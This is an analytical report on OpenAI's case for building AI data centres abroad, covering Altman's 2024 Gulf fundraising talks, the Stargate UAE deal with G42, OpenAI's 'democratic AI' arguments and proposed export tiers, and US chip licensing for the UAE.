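# OpenAI's position on building AI computing capacity abroad: Stargate UAE and OpenAI for Countries

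## Background, and the reported 2024 talks with Gulf investors

OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, argues that US firms should help other countries build the data centres that AI runs on, with the US government's support and consent, so that more of the world uses American rather than Chinese AI. The largest project to result is Stargate UAE, a planned data-centre cluster in Abu Dhabi that OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 announced in May 2025. By then Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had been seeking Gulf money for chips and data centres for about a year and a half. Almost everything publicly known about those earlier talks comes from press reports based mostly on anonymous sources.

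### Compute, power and chips

"Compute" is the industry's word for computing capacity, mostly specialised chips housed in data centres. AI companies use it for training, which makes a model, and for inference, which runs the finished model to answer users. Both uses have grown. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *AI energy use* that the power needed to train leading models has been doubling every year. OpenAI's capacity went from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and a projected 1.9 in 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it could have grown even faster*, while revenue rose tenfold. The figures come from OpenAI's finance chief, Friar (2026), in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, and she believes the company would have grown faster with more compute. The figures don't prove this, since growing demand would raise both capacity and revenue, and OpenAI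 has an interest in making the claim because it is raising money for data centres.

The industry measures a data centre's size in gigawatts (GW) of electrical power. One gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts, the output of a large nuclear plant (Quartz, 2026). A standard Nvidia rack, a cabinet a little over two metres tall, holds 72 chips and draws more than 100 kilowatts, enough for 100 American homes, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. A gigawatt can therefore power at most 10,000 such racks, or about 720,000 chips, and fewer once cooling is included. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre costs around $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware.

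Money alone cannot quickly buy the power and chips that AI data centres need. The energy researcher Alex de Vries pointed out to Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI reportedly wants to build 5-gigawatt data centers*, that data centres run around the clock, so they can make little use of the spare capacity a grid keeps for peak hours. Chips are a separate bottleneck. Nvidia designs most of the ones AI companies want, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes them in plants (fabs) that cost tens of billions of dollars each and take years to build.

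US companies also need a government licence to export certain advanced chips to the UAE, as Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University explained to Nover in *Sam Altman's wish on a $7 trillion star*. Washington's main worry is China, which it has tried to cut off from advanced chips, because a chip in a third country might end up serving a Chinese buyer. An Emirati fund can therefore pay for a data centre and an Emirati utility can power it, but the US Commerce Department decides whether the data centre gets the best American chips.

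### G42 and MGX

G42 is Abu Dhabi's leading AI company. It grew out of a research effort that the UAE's spy chief and Peng Xiao, a Chinese-born and American-educated technologist, formally launched in 2018, according to a May 2024 Washington Post report carried by the Sun Journal. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser, chairs G42. Global Finance's *Altman Ups AI Arms Race* reports that he also chairs two of the state funds Altman courted, the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority and ADQ. Altman's requests for Abu Dhabi money were therefore largely requests to Sheikh Tahnoun.

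G42 built its business partly through partnerships with Chinese companies, and much of the UAE's telecoms and data-centre equipment came from Huawei, whose equipment the United States bans. In April 2024 Microsoft (2024) announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake and a board seat. The Post reported that, before the deal, the Biden administration won assurances that G42 would divest from Chinese firms, remove Chinese technology from its data centres and work to stop advanced capabilities leaking to China. A G42 executive told the Post that the company was "going all in on the U.S. relationship". The UAE's AI minister, Omar Sultan Al Olama, had been more cautious in January, saying "We cannot afford to choose sides absolutely."

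Abu Dhabi announced the technology investment company MGX on 11 March 2024, with G42 and the sovereign wealth fund Mubadala as founding partners (*Abu Dhabi Launches Comprehensive Global Investment Strategy on Artificial Intelligence*, UAE Embassy website, 2024). Sheikh Tahnoun also chairs MGX. Its first capital came from Abu Dhabi's government, and its remit covers AI infrastructure and semiconductors, according to The Edge Malaysia. MGX later became a shareholder in OpenAI, according to Semafor's *Sam Altman calls off Abu Dhabi visit*.

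OpenAI's formal tie to Abu Dhabi predates MGX. In October 2023 G42 announced a partnership to sell services built on OpenAI's models in finance, energy, healthcare and the public sector. G42 would also give priority in its own infrastructure to OpenAI's local and regional inference on Microsoft's Azure data centres. The companies disclosed no financial details, according to Gulf News' *ChatGPT creator OpenAI partners with Abu Dhabi's G42*. The deal was mainly for distribution, with some server capacity, and was very different from what Altman was by then discussing in private.

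### From a chip start-up to a global building programme

The first reports described a fairly modest plan. In the weeks before OpenAI's board briefly removed him in November 2023, Altman had been travelling to the Middle East to raise money for a chip company code-named Tigris, according to *Sam Altman was fundraising in the Middle East* (Ludlow and Vance, 2023). The company would design processors to compete with Nvidia's and lower the cost of running ChatGPT. Altman wanted tens of billions of dollars for Tigris and a separate consumer device, and had talked to SoftBank, Mubadala and Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund.

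By January 2024, the plan had moved from designing chips to making them. Ludlow, Bass and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman is fundraising for a network of AI chips*, reported that Altman wanted a worldwide network of chip factories, run with established manufacturers. The talks with G42 alone had focused on raising $8 billion to $10 billion.

In February 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was talking to investors, including the UAE government, about a project to expand the world's capacity to make chips and run AI, at a cost of several trillion dollars. The report's opening paragraphs, which Slashdot reproduced in *Sam Altman Seeks Trillions of Dollars To Reshape Business of Chips*, attribute the figure of $5 trillion to $7 trillion to one unnamed person. Global chip sales in 2023 were $527 billion. Altman had met Sheikh Tahnoun, SoftBank's Masayoshi Son, US Commerce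 Secretary Gina Raimondo and representatives of TSMC, according to a summary in The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman aims to build trillion-dollar AI chip infrastructure*. Under the plan, Middle Eastern investors would supply the money, and TSMC would build and run the plants, preferably in the United States. Altman had also suggested building dozens of plants within a few years, according to eNCA's *OpenAI chief looking to raise trillions to reshape semiconductor sector*.

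In April Altman was back in the UAE, pitching a coalition of governments and companies to expand the supply of chips, energy and data centres, Bloomberg Law reported in *OpenAI's Altman Pitches Global AI Coalition on Middle East Trip* (2024). The Post reported in May that there had been at least four fundraising trips to the country and that the venture was known internally as InfraCo. It would buy chips, land and power and serve customers besides OpenAI. Altman wanted hundreds of billions of dollars for it.

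The fullest account, *OpenAI's plan to make artificial intelligence flow like electricity* (Metz and Mickle, 2024), appeared in the New York Times that September and drew on nine unnamed people close to the discussions. Metz and Mickle wrote that Altman's original plan called for the UAE to pay for several chip plants, each costing up to $43 billion. According to the longer version of their report, published in the Oman Observer as *Behind OpenAI's audacious plan to make AI flow like electricity* (2024), the new plants would cut TSMC's manufacturing costs, which would let Nvidia sell more chips for OpenAI and others to put in new data centres. Altman and his colleagues discussed placing some of these data centres in the UAE because it had spare electricity while American sites were short of it, though this does not establish that the Emirati surplus could supply gigawatt-scale sites. OpenAI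 discussed the funding with MGX.

Gulf states had provided equity and credit to American technology companies for two decades, according to Phenomenal World (2026). Under Altman's plan, the UAE would still be an investor, but it might also host the machines, which would be a new role for the Gulf.

### What the $7 trillion would have bought

Shortly after he began raising money, Altman told TSMC's executives in Taiwan that his vision would take $7 trillion, many years, 36 chip plants and additional data centres, the Times reported, citing two people briefed on the conversation. At the top price of $43 billion each, 36 plants would cost about $1.55 trillion, or 22 per cent of the $7 trillion.

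The Times report assigns the remainder to data centres without breaking it down. The Information had reported in February that Altman was privately describing the $7 trillion more broadly, as the total that all participants would have to invest over a period of years in chip manufacturing and in real estate and power for data centres. If so, he was never trying to raise the whole sum himself. This explanation is plausible and makes the figure less absurd, though it is still large. At Epoch AI's later estimate of $44 billion per gigawatt, the remaining $5.4 trillion would pay for more than 120 GW of data centres, about 200 times what OpenAI had in 2024. Nobody has published the actual split, the number of years or the share that Altman hoped the UAE would contribute.

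People who knew the chip business criticised the plan. TSMC's executives began calling Altman a "podcasting bro", according to one of the Times's sources, and they considered even a few extra plants a grave financial risk. Alexis Serfaty of the consultancy Eurasia Group told Nover that the sum was "preposterously high and also seemingly arbitrary", and that too few people know how to run an advanced chip plant. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, expected the world to need $1 trillion of new data centres within four or five years, and joked that $7 trillion would buy all the GPUs (the type of chip Nvidia sells).

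OpenAI never denied that talks were under way. It told the Journal that it was having productive discussions about "global infrastructure and supply chains for chips, energy and data centers" and would keep the US government informed. Altman wrote on X that the world needed more fabs, energy and data centres than anyone was planning to build. In a post quoted in *Sam Altman's $7 trillion AI chip dream has him rounding on critics* (Daniel, 2024), he told his critics that they could "grind to help secure our collective future" or write Substacks about why it would fail.

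On stage with Intel's chief executive that month, Altman denied having said that $7 trillion would be necessary. "You can always find some anonymous source to say something, I guess," he said, according to Fierce Electronics. In September, OpenAI spokeswoman Liz Bourgeois said, "We are not, nor have we ever been considering multitrillion-dollar projects." She said a worldwide build-out "by everyone" could cost trillions of dollars over several decades, but put OpenAI's own plans at hundreds of billions.

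Her statement is broadly consistent with The Information's version, since both treat the trillions as combined spending by OpenAI and others. Altman's denial is harder to reconcile with the account of the two people who told the Times what he said in Taiwan, and no recording or document has surfaced to show who was wrong. By August 2025 he was publicly predicting that OpenAI would spend trillions of dollars on data centres (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI 'totally screwed up' its GPT-5 launch*). That makes it somewhat more plausible that he named such a figure in early 2024, but does not establish what he asked for.

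### Washington, and the turn to building at home

Some of the resistance in Washington predated the Journal's report of talks about raising trillions of dollars. In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, the Republican who chaired the House select committee on China, urged Raimondo to consider sanctions on G42 and 13 of its subsidiaries and affiliates, citing its relationships with Huawei and other blacklisted Chinese companies. After the report, US officials were also uneasy about foreign control of a strategic chip supply and about how much power over the AI market Abu Dhabi would gain. The Times reported that some White House officials and congressional leaders feared data centres and plants in the UAE would give China a back door to the technology. Sihao Huang of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, told the newspaper that some Emirati universities had worked with Chinese universities linked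 to Beijing's military.

Critics also questioned whether the money should go abroad. *Silicon Valley Should Carefully Assess Its AI and Semiconductor Dealings*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposed that AI companies join the government in funding advanced chip-making and a national computing programme instead of raising billions for data centres in the Middle East.

Yet the administration was not wholly opposed. The White House had brought executives from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google together with Sheikh Tahnoun in June 2023, and its officials were using American technology to persuade the UAE to drop Chinese suppliers. "This is a trust but verify scenario," one of them told the Post. Altman was on a text-message thread with Raimondo. The dispute inside Washington seems to have been over terms and how far to trust G42's break with China.

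All nine of the Times's sources said Altman scaled his plan down to hundreds of billions of dollars and decided to win over US officials by first helping to build data centres in the United States. The Post had reported a similar sum in May, so either Altman had already made the cut by then or the larger figure had always included other companies' money. OpenAI also kept looking abroad, exploring a 5 GW project in Japan, where an official laughed at the request, and a North Sea site in Germany that would draw 7 GW from offshore wind.

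In September 2024 Altman presented an OpenAI study at the White House. *Infrastructure Is Destiny* called for American data centres of 5 GW, each with two million chips and costing $100 billion. Altman promised as many as 500,000 jobs. Joe Dominguez, who runs the nuclear power company Constellation Energy, said he did not believe a site of that size was feasible. The price also looks low, since Epoch AI's later estimate would put 5 GW of servers at $220 billion. In a blog post the same month, quoted in Fortune (2024), Altman warned that without enough infrastructure AI would become a resource "that wars get fought over" and mostly a tool for the rich.

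He kept the UAE in the pitch, telling the officials that if the United States would not work with the Emiratis, China would. He had made a similar argument in a July op-ed. OpenAI also hired Chris Lehane, a lawyer from the Clinton White House, to run global policy, and two Commerce Department staff who had worked on the CHIPS Act, which subsidises American chip plants.

OpenAI began with the American part of its strategy. At the White House in January 2025, on the second day of Donald Trump's new term, OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced Stargate, a programme to spend $500 billion on US data centres over four years. The Information reported that Stargate's first site was in Abilene, Texas.

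The evidence that Altman sought Emirati money for AI infrastructure in 2024 is much stronger than the evidence for the reported figures. Bloomberg, the Journal, the Post and the Times all reported that he sought it, and the later reports agree that the plan moved from chip plants towards data centres. Their anonymous sources may overlap, so the reports may not be fully independent, but OpenAI confirmed that it was discussing chips, energy and data centres, and Al Olama told the Times on the record that there "is a business case" for such a deal. The $5 trillion to $7 trillion range comes from one person and the figure of 36 plants from two, and no term sheet is public. Whether Abu Dhabi ever offered a specific amount, or asked for chips or a data centre of its own in return, remains unknown.

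## OpenAI's stated case for building abroad

When Altman told White House officials in 2024 that China would work with the Emiratis if the United States refused, he was giving the short version of an argument that OpenAI went on to publish at length. Put together from the company's documents, it has four steps:

1. Many countries will soon build AI infrastructure.
2. Countries that cannot use American systems will use Chinese ones.
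3. The choice is hard to reverse, and it carries political values with it.
4. American companies should therefore build data centres abroad, with Washington's agreement, and partner countries should also invest in American ones.

### How the argument took shape

Altman's July 2024 op-ed in the Washington Post was mostly about America. He wrote that the world faced a strategic choice over who would control AI, which he called the "urgent question of our time" (Ma, 2024, *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure 'democratic AI' will defeat 'authoritarian AI'*). In the long extracts published by Axios (2024), he set out four tasks: better security, far more data centres and power plants, "commercial diplomacy", and some form of global governance. Foreign data centres came under diplomacy. Altman assumed that countries were "racing to build" them and asked Washington for clear rules on which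 chips and data the centres could hold, but he did not yet propose that American companies build them.

Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, added the second step of the argument that October. He told Albergotti (2024), in *Sam Altman's political 'guru' on the US election and democratic AI*, that "swing states" in Africa, the Middle East and elsewhere would have to choose between the United States and China. In March 2025, Lehane (2025) wrote to the White House science office, which was drafting President Trump's AI Action Plan, that hundreds of billions of dollars were waiting to be invested in AI infrastructure. He said the money would go to projects backed by the Chinese Communist Party unless the United States moved fast.

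In *Introducing OpenAI for Countries*, published on 7 May, OpenAI (2025) offered governments data centres on their own soil, a customised ChatGPT and a joint start-up fund, in coordination with the US government. In return, partner countries would invest in Stargate. The company wanted ten projects in the first phase. The next day Altman told a Senate committee, "we want the whole world on the US stack", meaning everything from chips to applications. Hendrix (2025) quoted the testimony in *OpenAI Is Wrapping Itself in the American Flag to Sell "Democratic AI"* and wrote that OpenAI's executives saw autocratic AI as the only alternative, citing Lehane's remark that the world would have to choose between the two.

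A month later OpenAI made its case to Europe. In its *Ideas to Power Democratic AI* (2025), Lehane urged the EU to be ambitious with its planned AI "gigafactories" and recalled that America and Europe had built the world's financial system together. OpenAI also wrote there that building enough infrastructure was vital to ensure that AI worldwide ran on "American rather than PRC [People's Republic of China] technology". In September 2025 OpenAI linked to the programme's guiding principles from the launch page, and in February 2026 it published limits on how far it would adapt ChatGPT for a government.

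### Which steps are argued and which assumed

There is evidence for the first step. OpenAI reported that many governments had asked for a Stargate of their own, and Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) reported that the company often heard this request at that year's AI summit in Paris. OpenAI's account warrants some skepticism because the company is describing demand for its own product. But Microsoft had promised to build public and sovereign data centres in Europe a week before OpenAI's launch, according to Chatham House's *The US–China AI race is forcing countries to reconsider who owns their digital infrastructure* (2025), so OpenAI was not the only company that saw a market.

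OpenAI mostly assumes the second step. Lehane cited Huawei and the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building and lending abroad, as precedents, but he named no country that had taken a Chinese AI project because it could not get an American one. The UAE's past reliance on Huawei gives his argument some support. But Hendrix pointed out that Europeans increasingly want technology of their own and that India hopes to offer a third option. The UAE may not intend to choose between the United States and China. A Tech Policy Press analysis describes it as using AI to make itself indispensable "to both allies and adversaries".

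Countries can also run Chinese models on American chips, since the Chinese company DeepSeek gives its models away. Kiril Evtimov, G42's chief technology officer, recommended open-source models for uses such as government services while sharing a stage with OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon (Schwartz, 2025, *OpenAI wants to help countries develop their own AI capabilities*). An American-built data centre therefore makes it more likely, but not certain, that a country will use American AI.

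OpenAI relies on analogy for the third step. In the op-ed, Altman wrote that "infrastructure is destiny" and argued that early broadband lines had kept the United States at the centre of the digital revolution for decades. Lehane instead cited the 1944 Bretton Woods conference, which built the world's financial system on the dollar and so, he said, helped to spread democratic values. He admitted that the comparison was "a little bit strained at the technological level". It is also strained politically, because the UAE has pegged its currency to the dollar for decades and is still a federation of monarchies.

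G42's promise to strip Chinese technology from its data centres also suggests that a country can reverse its choice, at a cost. The claim about values is more convincing for models than for buildings and chips, since a model's developer decides which topics the model will discuss. The Preamble's *The Myth of "Democratic AI"* noted that DeepSeek's models operate under Beijing's censorship rules.

Even if the first three steps hold, the fourth depends on there being a reason to build abroad, since OpenAI could serve foreign users from Texas. OpenAI's reason is that governments want their data kept at home and AI fitted to local needs. Global expansion is also one key to making OpenAI's enormous investments pay off, as Axios observed. OpenAI would therefore have had a commercial reason to build abroad even if China were no threat, though that does not make its argument wrong.

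### What OpenAI means by democratic AI

The launch text defines democratic AI as AI that "protects and incorporates long-standing democratic principles", and OpenAI gave three examples of them:

- People are free to choose how they work with AI and direct it.
- Governments do not use AI to amass control.
- A free market ensures free competition.

The version that Lehane had sent to the White House two months earlier included two conditions that are missing from the launch text. Users and developers had to follow common safety standards in exchange for their freedom, and governments also had to refrain from using AI to threaten or coerce other states.

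Neither version of the definition mentions elections. Both describe how people and governments use AI, so a monarchy could in principle meet them. The second part would be the hardest for an authoritarian government to meet, and OpenAI did not explain how anyone would check compliance. The third part is hard to reconcile with Lehane's request, in the same submission, that Washington coordinate global bans on Huawei chips and other Chinese-aligned AI infrastructure. He could reply that state-subsidised firms do not compete fairly. Still, Altman wants the whole world to use American technology, so "democratic" now means nearly the same thing as "American".

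In a 2026 statement of principles, OpenAI set a higher standard, writing that key decisions about AI should be made "via democratic processes and with egalitarian principles", but the UAE has no national process of that kind.

### The three-tier export proposal

Lehane's March 2025 submission contains OpenAI's only detailed scheme for deciding which countries should get American AI. The scheme would have amended the AI diffusion rule, a Biden-era regulation that sorted countries into three tiers and limited exports of advanced chips and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

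Borrowing two terms from business planning, Lehane defined the total addressable market as the whole world except China and its few allies, and the serviceable addressable market as the countries that would prefer to build on "democratic rails". He wanted Washington to help as many of those countries as possible commit to doing so. His proposal kept the rule's three tiers but widened the top one.

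| Tier | Countries | Access to American AI |
|---|---|---|
| I | US allies, and countries that commit to democratic AI principles and pose a fairly low risk of chip diversion | No national cap on computing capacity, but security conditions apply |
| II | Only countries with a history of failing to keep controlled chips or other US technology from Tier III | Advanced chips for buyers that meet the Tier I conditions and accept further safeguards |
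| III | China, a small group aligned with it, and any country under a US arms embargo | None, with strict and possibly wider export controls |

Chip diversion means passing controlled chips, or access to them, to a buyer the export licence does not allow. To prevent it, Lehane suggested that data centres in Tier I countries should use no Chinese-made equipment, have no ties to the military or intelligence services of Tier III countries, and remain under the control of companies headquartered in Tier I countries. Operators would also have to protect model weights and vet staff. The sites could not support military or intelligence missions for Tier III countries or for "human rights violators", which he did not define.

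Buyers in Tier II would need all of this plus extra corporate controls and technical protections, such as security features built into the chips. Their governments could move up a tier by adopting democratic AI principles and managing diversion better.

The government never adopted the scheme. The Trump administration had rescinded the diffusion rule by 12 May 2025 after opposition from industry, according to Hendrix, and the tiers ended with it. They still show the standards OpenAI proposed two months before it announced a project in Abu Dhabi.

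### Where the UAE would fall

The UAE does not belong in Tier III, because it is not under a US arms embargo and the American government has sought it as a partner.

It is doubtful whether the UAE fits Tier I, which Lehane reserved for allies and for countries that deploy AI "in ways that promote more freedoms for their citizens". Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties, classed the UAE as "Not Free" with 18 points out of 100, a score cited in the Financial Times' *The US government has most to gain from 'OpenAI for countries'*. The score measures the country's political system rather than its use of AI, but The Preamble reported that the UAE already runs facial recognition databases and uses AI tools to monitor critics and activists. An Emirati promise to follow democratic AI principles might have satisfied the word "commit", but it would have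 been hard to reconcile with that record.

Tier II covers countries that have failed to stop diversion. The Chinese ties that worried Washington in 2024 were reasons to fear diversion, but they don't by themselves prove that controlled chips reached China. The UAE would be in Tier II if Washington had such proof, and otherwise would fit no tier, because Lehane's tiers don't cover an unfree country with no record of diversion.

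The UAE most plausibly belongs in Tier II, which is meant for countries that need more safeguards. Stargate UAE could then have gone ahead, but under Lehane's conditions a company based in the United States or another Tier I country would have had to control the site. G42, which has its headquarters in Abu Dhabi, could not have done so. A ban on intelligence work for human rights violators would also have been difficult to enforce, because G42's chairman is the UAE's national security adviser. By OpenAI's own criteria, then, the UAE was a country to which America might sell chips under close supervision, but a poor candidate to represent democratic AI.

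### The objection from the UAE's political system

OpenAI made the UAE the first partner in its OpenAI for Countries programme. In *Introducing Stargate UAE*, it described the programme as "rooted in democratic values, open markets, and trusted partnerships" and hoped that the deal would begin a "democratically powered AI network". Critics saw a contradiction, because the UAE's hereditary rulers face no competitive national election, and some also thought the deal was dangerous.

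Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, told The Preamble why this is dangerous: "You can't conflate governments and humans." Where a government does not protect free expression, giving it AI helps it control its citizens' rights. The Preamble also reported that executives on the project described building Arabic data sets that leave out "culturally or religiously sensitive" material. In a country without a free press, the government has a large influence over what counts as sensitive.

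In Malaysia, days after the UAE announcement, Kwon said OpenAI would fit its help to each country's needs: "We'll provide the engine, and they're going to be providing the steering." This answers the complaint that small countries will depend on an American company, but it strengthens Duffy's complaint, because in Abu Dhabi the government would be steering. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, called the investment "hugely beneficial for the United States", according to Schwartz, but he was answering critics worried about China, and his point doesn't concern Emirati citizens.

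Lehane made his comments before the deal, so they don't answer criticism of it, but they contain the best available defence. When he listed the Middle East among the swing states, he was asking which great power a country would side with, whatever its system of government. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions* reports that some Washington experts reason similarly and think America's lead in chips might draw the UAE away from China. On this view, the UAE will have powerful AI anyway, and an American supplier can at least attach conditions. Lehane also told Axios at the programme's launch, "We do want to make sure we're protecting individual freedoms."

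The strength of this defence depends on the conditions. The clearest are in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere*, OpenAI's February 2026 policy on adapting ChatGPT. OpenAI will not allow any deployment, including those under OpenAI for Countries, to enable persecution or mass surveillance. Local versions of ChatGPT may change language and tone but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". If a law requires OpenAI to remove information, ChatGPT will tell the user what type is missing and why.

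These are real limits, and a Chinese supplier would be unlikely to offer them. But they still allow censorship, since a government that outlaws criticism of its rulers can have that criticism removed as long as users see a notice. The promises about balance and notices cover OpenAI's own consumer products. An Emirati ministry that built a service on OpenAI's models would be bound only by the broader red lines. OpenAI named no outside body to check whether any of these commitments are kept.

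OpenAI's financial interest in Abu Dhabi has grown. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* that Altman signed four agreements there in November 2026, ranging from government permits to the investments of the state fund Mubadala. Funds in the region were also discussing a share in a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion, according to Lee (2026) in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*. A company that needs a government's money will find it harder to refuse that government's requests. OpenAI's rival Anthropic is in a similar position. The Intercept (2026) reported that Abu Dhabi owned part of Anthropic when the company argued in May 2026 that America and its allies must stay ahead of authoritarian governments.

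### The July 2026 principles

OpenAI came closest to conceding the objection in July 2026, in its *Principles for National Security Partnerships*. It wrote that some important American allies or partners, which it did not name, "may not fit neatly within a democracy-based framework". For such countries, strategic alignment "may matter" but should not be decisive. OpenAI would also weigh democratic governance, human rights, oversight, the strength of the law and the risks of the particular use. It reserved the right to suspend or end a partnership.

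The principles rule out mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions without human judgment, and uses that evade the law or oversight. OpenAI defines the surveillance it opposes as "unauthorized or unconstrained" and includes uses such as retaliating against people for lawfully exercising their rights. Courts and legislatures decide what is authorised and lawful in a democracy, but the ruler largely decides in an absolute monarchy, so the ban would protect Emiratis only if OpenAI applied a stricter standard than Emirati law.

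These principles govern national security and law enforcement uses, so they would apply to a request from the Emirati police. They don't cover where OpenAI puts data centres, including Stargate UAE, or civilian work such as the permits agreement. *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) lists OpenAI's cyber-defence partner countries, all of them democracies, including Australia, Japan, Germany and Poland. OpenAI seems to have been more selective about who gets its security tools than about who hosts its data centres.

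### Keeping frontier compute in America

Other critics, less concerned with Emirati politics, want the computing capacity behind the most advanced AI to stay in the United States, where rivals would find it harder to reach. OpenAI says it agrees. Its May 2025 paper on the programme's security lists "maintain the world's most advanced AI infrastructure in America" as one of three guiding principles. OpenAI presents foreign sites as an addition to American ones, and cites its partners' promised investment in US data centres as proof that building abroad helps it build at home.

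The planned sizes fit this account, at least for the UAE. At Epoch AI's estimate of $44 billion per gigawatt, the $500 billion planned for the American Stargate programme would buy about 11 GW, compared with 1 GW for Stargate UAE. But ten foreign projects the size of Stargate UAE would almost match the American total. That would not necessarily break OpenAI's principle, because "most advanced" does not limit how much it builds elsewhere. In the UAE announcement, OpenAI used even looser wording, describing Stargate as a plan to build "frontier-scale compute capacity around the world".

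Foreign sites add to total computing capacity if American data centres are short of electricity, because the chips sent to Abu Dhabi would otherwise have sat idle. If American sites have power but lack chips, each chip shipped abroad is one fewer at home. The best evidence would therefore be delivery dates and the reasons for delays at OpenAI's US sites. OpenAI's case would be weaker if it cancelled or shrank an American project while a foreign one went ahead, or if the newest chips reached Abu Dhabi first. It would be stronger if Emirati money paid for American capacity that no other investor was going to fund. But the UAE had already pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States before the Stargate deal, so a payment out of that pledge would show very little.

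## The Stargate UAE agreement: terms, chip licences and security

The Stargate UAE contract is not public, but the companies and the two governments outlined the deal in announcements in May 2025. Permission to ship the chips came in stages over the next fourteen months.

### What the partners announced

On 15 May 2025, during Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the American and Emirati governments unveiled a 5 GW campus that would cover ten square miles. G42 would build the campus and operate it with several American companies, according to the Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). A week later G42, OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, SoftBank and Cisco announced Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster on the campus, with the first 200 MW due in 2026.

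*Global tech alliance launches 'Stargate UAE'* (2025), on the UAE president's website, mohamedbinzayed.ae, describes how the partners divide the work. G42 builds the cluster, and OpenAI and Oracle operate it. Nvidia supplies its GB300 systems, and Cisco supplies the network and its security. SoftBank is also a partner, but the article doesn't state its role.

None of the announcements says who will own the buildings or the chips. G42 is the most likely owner, since it is the builder and the US government later licensed it to buy chips. If so, OpenAI would be a tenant that also helps run the machines. It is unknown how much of the gigawatt OpenAI has agreed to use, for how long and at what price.

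The Commerce Department said the campus's computing capacity was for "US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers". Hyperscalers, such as Microsoft and Google, run very large cloud services and can sell to Emirati customers. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, said the platform would let every UAE government agency connect its data to the most advanced models. The restriction therefore limits who can run the computers, but the Emirati state can still use them as a customer.

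OpenAI also announced that the UAE would be the first country to "enable ChatGPT nationwide", and promised that people across the country would be able to access its technology. It did not mention a price or a free subscription, though people often misread the announcement as a promise of free ChatGPT Plus, the paid version, for every resident.

### The Emirati investment in America

OpenAI said the deal covered both the cluster in Abu Dhabi and Emirati investment in Stargate's American data centres, but it gave no figure for the American investment. Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, wrote that the UAE would fund American AI infrastructure "at least as large and powerful as that in the UAE", according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE*. Brett McGurk, a former White House official who now advises Cisco, spoke of Gulf states reinvesting "dollar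 for dollar" in an interview quoted in the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*.

Matching capacity and matching dollars are different promises. By Epoch AI's cost estimate, matching the capacity of Stargate UAE would take about $44 billion, and matching the whole campus would take five times as much. Matching dollars could cost the UAE much less if American tenants pay for some of the chips in Abu Dhabi.

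It is also unclear how much the UAE has paid. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, reported in *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) that the UAE had reaffirmed its commitment to "matching investments" in July 2026, but the bureau named no sum or project. The Emirati trade minister, Thani Al Zeyoudi, said that month that his country was ahead of schedule on its $1.4 trillion pledge, but that pledge covers much more than AI. MGX had already invested in the American Stargate programme before the deal, so its original stake can't count as a result of it.

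In *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) found it unclear what the United States had received for relaxing its controls that summer. Lee reported that Gulf funds were in talks in November about taking a share in OpenAI's next financing round, but that investment would not settle the question, because OpenAI could spend the money anywhere.

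### From framework to licences

The US and UAE governments agreed to the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership in May 2025. It allowed for up to 500,000 of Nvidia's latest chips a year, according to The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. The agreement was not itself an export licence. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* noted that G42 stood to receive far more computing power than the Biden administration's diffusion rule would have permitted.

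This sharply reversed US policy. In late 2023 the Biden administration had effectively barred Nvidia's best chips from the UAE and Saudi Arabia because of their ties to Chinese companies, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI thaw*. Chinese suppliers responded by offering Gulf states AI platforms with few or no limits on their use. This is better evidence than any OpenAI offered for its claim that countries refused American systems will turn to Chinese ones. But according to the same account, Gulf policymakers preferred American technology, and the UAE kept asking for it.

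The first licences, in October 2025, reportedly went to a limited set of companies that did not include G42. A G42 spokesperson replied that the company could safely house and own the most advanced chips, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025). The Commerce Department approved sales to G42 on 19 November, according to *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025). The department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* authorised G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. Business Recorder valued that many chips at about $1 billion.

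This was 7 per cent of the framework's annual maximum. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said in January 2026 that the first deliveries would bring the initial 200 MW of Stargate UAE online, but 35,000 chips may be too few for that. *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (Mattone, 2026) says the finished 5 GW campus could hold 2.5 million processors, or 100,000 for every 200 MW. At that density, 35,000 chips would fill about a third of the first phase, or about 70 per cent if Commerce was counting GB300 modules, which carry two processors each. Xiao may also have been expecting further licences.

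Commerce made the approval conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", but it was still discussing them with the companies when it announced the sale. Hawkins's *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE's G42, Saudis' Humain* reports that people familiar with the approvals would not describe the conditions. G42 said it would govern the chips through its Regulated Technology Environment, a compliance system that it says follows Commerce guidelines (AAP's *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*).

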